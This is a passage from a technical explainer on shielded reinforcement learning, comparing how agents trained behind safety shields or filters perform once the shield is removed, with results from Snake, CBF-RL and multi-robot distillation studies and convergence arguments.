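Inference also needs evidence, which may come too late. If the tailwind starts just as the vehicle at $d=16$ holds its speed, the first sign is that the vehicle reaches $d=10$ instead of $d=11$. By then it can no longer stop in time, however quickly the program corrects its model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead starts with a strict shield and relaxes it as statistically sound measurements come in. Experts write a safety model that includes what the agent currently knows, and a theorem prover helps establish in advance that the shield is safe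 for each state of knowledge. Such a shield could require 14 cells until measurements had ruled out a tailwind, and 10 after that. The lower figure would stay safe only while the air remained still, so the designers would also have to model how quickly the wind can change.

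## Does an agent trained behind a shield learn to be safe without it?

An agent trained behind a shield often does not learn to be safe without it. The shield prevents the crashes that an ordinary agent would learn from, so the agent may finish training without learning to avoid the actions the shield blocked. If the designers then switch the shield off, perhaps because it is too slow for a robot's computer, the agent may take those actions.

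Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall earns more reward the faster it drives. At $d=15$, $v=5$, the shield lets it hold its speed, but at $d=14$ the shield makes it brake. The agent learns that holding its speed earns high reward at 15 cells or more, but it never experiences the result of doing so at 14. A neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar states, so it will probably rate holding speed highly at 14 cells too. Without the shield, the vehicle then holds its speed there and can no longer stop in time.

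### What to record about a blocked action

When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can treat the blocked action in three ways:

- It can record only the action that the agent carried out. Braking gets the reward, and the estimate for holding speed changes only through the network's generalisation.
- It can give the blocked action the same reward as its replacement. The agent then learns to rate holding speed as highly as braking, because both had the same result.
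- It can give the blocked action a penalty. Könighofer and colleagues call a shield that does this an *informed shield*. Theirs penalises every action that it blocks in the states the agent visits, including actions that the agent never proposed.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent receives penalties, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. But Scarbro and colleagues write that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is true if the final policy is a fixed table that names one allowed action for each state, but it may not be true of a network that compares all actions, because the network's ratings of the blocked ones may be arbitrary. Scarbro and colleagues also suggest keeping the shield as a monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

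### *Snake* with and without the shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested this in two-player *Snake*, using the online shield described earlier. Their simplest agent based its decisions only on the distance to the next apple. They trained one version of it behind the shield and another without it, and each then played 100 games with the shield in place. The version trained behind the shield won 96 games, and the other won 54.

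The result suggests that shielded training helps an agent that keeps its shield. It doesn't show whether the agent learned to avoid collisions, because the agent had no information about the other snake's position. The paper is also somewhat unclear about whether the agent trained without a shield used a shield in these games.

The other experiments used deep Q-learning, with a neural network that received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples. One agent trained without a shield and another behind a shield that blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1%. Two more trained with informed shields, with limits of 1% and 50%. The penalty for each blocked action was 100 points, the same as for losing the game.

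The table shows the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to win by cutting off the other snake, a risky tactic. Each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
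| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

During training, all three shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. After training, they earned less than it did when all four ran without the shield. With the shield on, the agents differed by no more than chance would explain, and they lost only when the other snake finished its apples first.

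A more cautious agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, showed much the same pattern. Without a shield at run time, the version trained unshielded again had the fewest collisions. The informed shield with the 1% limit did lead to markedly fewer collisions than the other two shields, though.

### Why the penalties did not close the gap

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield's penalties may come too early. An unshielded snake loses points when it crashes. The informed shield penalises the agent for choosing a corridor where it might crash several steps later, so the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with the danger.

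This explanation has some problems. An early penalty should make learning easier, because the agent doesn't have to work out from a later crash which corridor was the mistake. The shield with the 50% limit penalised only the corridors most likely to end in a crash. If distance from the crash were the main difficulty, its agent should have learned more than the agent trained with the stricter shield. It instead won slightly fewer games, though the difference of 35 may be due to chance.

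The size of the penalty may matter more. The agent lost as many points for a corridor with a 2% risk as for one certain to end in a crash, so the penalties didn't help it tell small risks from large ones. The shield also kept the snake out of tight spots, so the agent got little practice at escaping from them. The experiments didn't test either possibility, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

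### Penalties that grow with the correction

Flat penalties are a particular problem when actions are continuous, such as speeds. Many shields for such actions replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so different proposals can lead to the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. A proposal just over the limit and one far beyond it earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which way to improve.

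Designers can treat the shield as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final layer. Aliasing does more harm when the shield is in the policy, because the learning signal that should pull an unsafe proposal back towards the limit disappears. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the shield's correction, which Markgraf and colleagues report often works better than a constant penalty or none. In a range of their tests, building the shield into the policy with suitable remedies worked at least as well as treating it as part of the environment.

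Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a graded penalty to prepare an agent for losing its filter. Let $h$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle and $v$ the speed at which the agent proposes to approach it. The filter limits this speed to $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, so the agent has to slow down as it gets closer. For an agent heading straight at the obstacle, the penalty term is

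$$r_{\text{penalty}}=\min(\alpha h-v,\,0)+e^{-(v-v_{\text{safe}})^2/\sigma^2}-1,$$

where $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered speed and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows. With $\alpha=1$ per second, $\sigma=0.5$ and half a metre to go, the filter cuts proposals of 0.6 and 1.5 metres per second to the same 0.5. But the penalty is 0.14 for the slower proposal and 1.98 for the faster one.

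Yang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles and tested them in 1,000 new environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When Yang and colleagues removed the filter after training, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success that remained, since training with both the penalty and the filter raised success by less than one percentage point over the penalty alone. The filter mainly prevented crashes during training. It may also help when conditions vary. With random disturbances, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of unfiltered tests, compared with 87.6% for the agent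 trained with only the penalty.

The same method trained a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb 30-centimetre stairs without a filter. But in the navigation task, removing the filter still led to about six fewer successes in every hundred attempts.

### Practising near-collisions that never happened

A penalty can teach the agent only about states it visits, and a good filter keeps the agent away from the most dangerous ones. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of robots. Its filter requires every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, while a trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot can sense.

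The robots were first trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network rates actions and another learns to choose those with high ratings. The filter made unsafe proposed actions harmless, so the rating network could overvalue them. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues then replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns by rating only actions that the robots carried out. They also generated artificial states in which robots were close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving towards them. In each state, a simple controller proposed an action, the filter corrected it, and the policy learned to imitate the corrected action. This step, called *distillation*, doesn't require any robot to enter these states.

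The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. All policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles. The test with 16 robots used two obstacles and no further training.

| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
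| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning only from executed actions prevented most collisions in the familiar setting but none of the failures in a crowd, where the robots met situations missing from their training data. Distillation made a larger difference. Distillation alone produced the safest policy in the crowd, but that policy only imitated the filtered controller and brought fewer robots to their goals (92.6%, compared with 99.6% for IQL combined with distillation).

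They also compared their method with CBF-RL. Without the filter, a single robot that was trained with CBF-RL and controlled its acceleration collided in at most 4% of episodes, while three such robots collided in 23% to 67%. With three robots and four obstacles, hardly any robots reached their goals, even with the filter on, because every route brought penalties for getting close to something. The comparison may understate how well CBF-RL works, because it used SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues had used a different learning algorithm.

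For robots that control their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small errors don't accumulate. Here $h$ is the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin $\rho$. If the policy never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than $\bar\nu$, and the robot starts with $h\ge 0$, then

$$h\ge-\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every later step. With a margin of 10 centimetres and $\alpha=1$ per second, a robot could exceed the limit by up to 0.1 metres per second for ever without a collision. The training error also bounds the probability of a collision, provided that the artificial states cover the situations the robots will meet. This is hard to ensure in a new environment.

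With local sensing, the final policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 300 in each of six settings. Zero collisions in 300 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% in that setting. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

### Fewer interventions are not the same as independence

Several design differences could explain why these agents did better without their filters than the informed *Snake* agents did. Yang's penalty grows with the size of the mistake. Distillation shows the agent a safe action instead of only marking an unsafe one, and it covers states that the agent never visited. The tests with 16 robots directly support distillation, but no one has tried these changes in *Snake*.

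Other methods teach the agent to work with its shield, which is an easier goal than being safe without it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that a drone's controller performed better if it had learned to account for the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Planned recovery also reduced the number of interventions, to 0.1 per episode in the easiest task. But if each of those interventions prevented a crash, the agent would still crash in about one run in ten without its shield.

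### Why learning converges behind a fixed shield

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this result carries over to a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the shield carries out when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, the agent in effect learns in an environment with

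$$P_\phi(s,a,s')=P(s,\phi(s,a),s'),\qquad R_\phi(s,a)=R(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The shield may choose replacements at random, as long as the probabilities stay the same. The agent must also observe any information the shield stores. In the water tank, for example, it must observe how recently the valve changed, or the same proposal will succeed at some times and fail at others for no apparent reason.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that if the filter blocks only actions that could take the agent out of the winning region, the agent can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. With a stricter fixed filter, the agent can still converge, but only to the best behaviour that filter permits, which for the hopping robot was standing still.

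The optimality result holds only if the agent keeps the same filter after training. In the combined MDP, a blocked action and its replacement have the same consequences and therefore the same long-term value:

$$Q_\phi(s,a)=Q_\phi(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

If proposing an unsafe action that the shield replaces earns the same reward as proposing the safe action directly, an optimal policy may choose either. An agent can therefore learn an optimal policy and still propose actions that would cause a crash without the shield. A penalty for blocked actions makes the safe proposal better, but it also changes the reward that the agent maximises. The agent may then avoid a good route because random exploration near the safety limit would bring too many penalties.

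### When the shield changes during training

If a shield changes over time, the same proposed action in the same state can have different results at different times. The agent then has no single $P_\phi$ to learn, and the convergence proof no longer applies. This affects shields that learn their model as they go and shields that are relaxed as the agent becomes more proficient, an option mentioned in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It also affects *FAITH* (2026), which trains the filter alongside the agent and keeps records of earlier unsafe states so that the filter doesn't forget them.

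Learning may still succeed when the shield changes during training. If the shield eventually stops changing, the usual argument applies from then on, provided that the agent still explores enough and adjusts its estimates fast enough to correct what it learned under earlier versions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* limits the changes with a safety budget, and the shield stops updating its bounds once the budget is spent. The agent can always see the current bounds and the remaining budget, so it can learn different behaviour for strict and relaxed shields.
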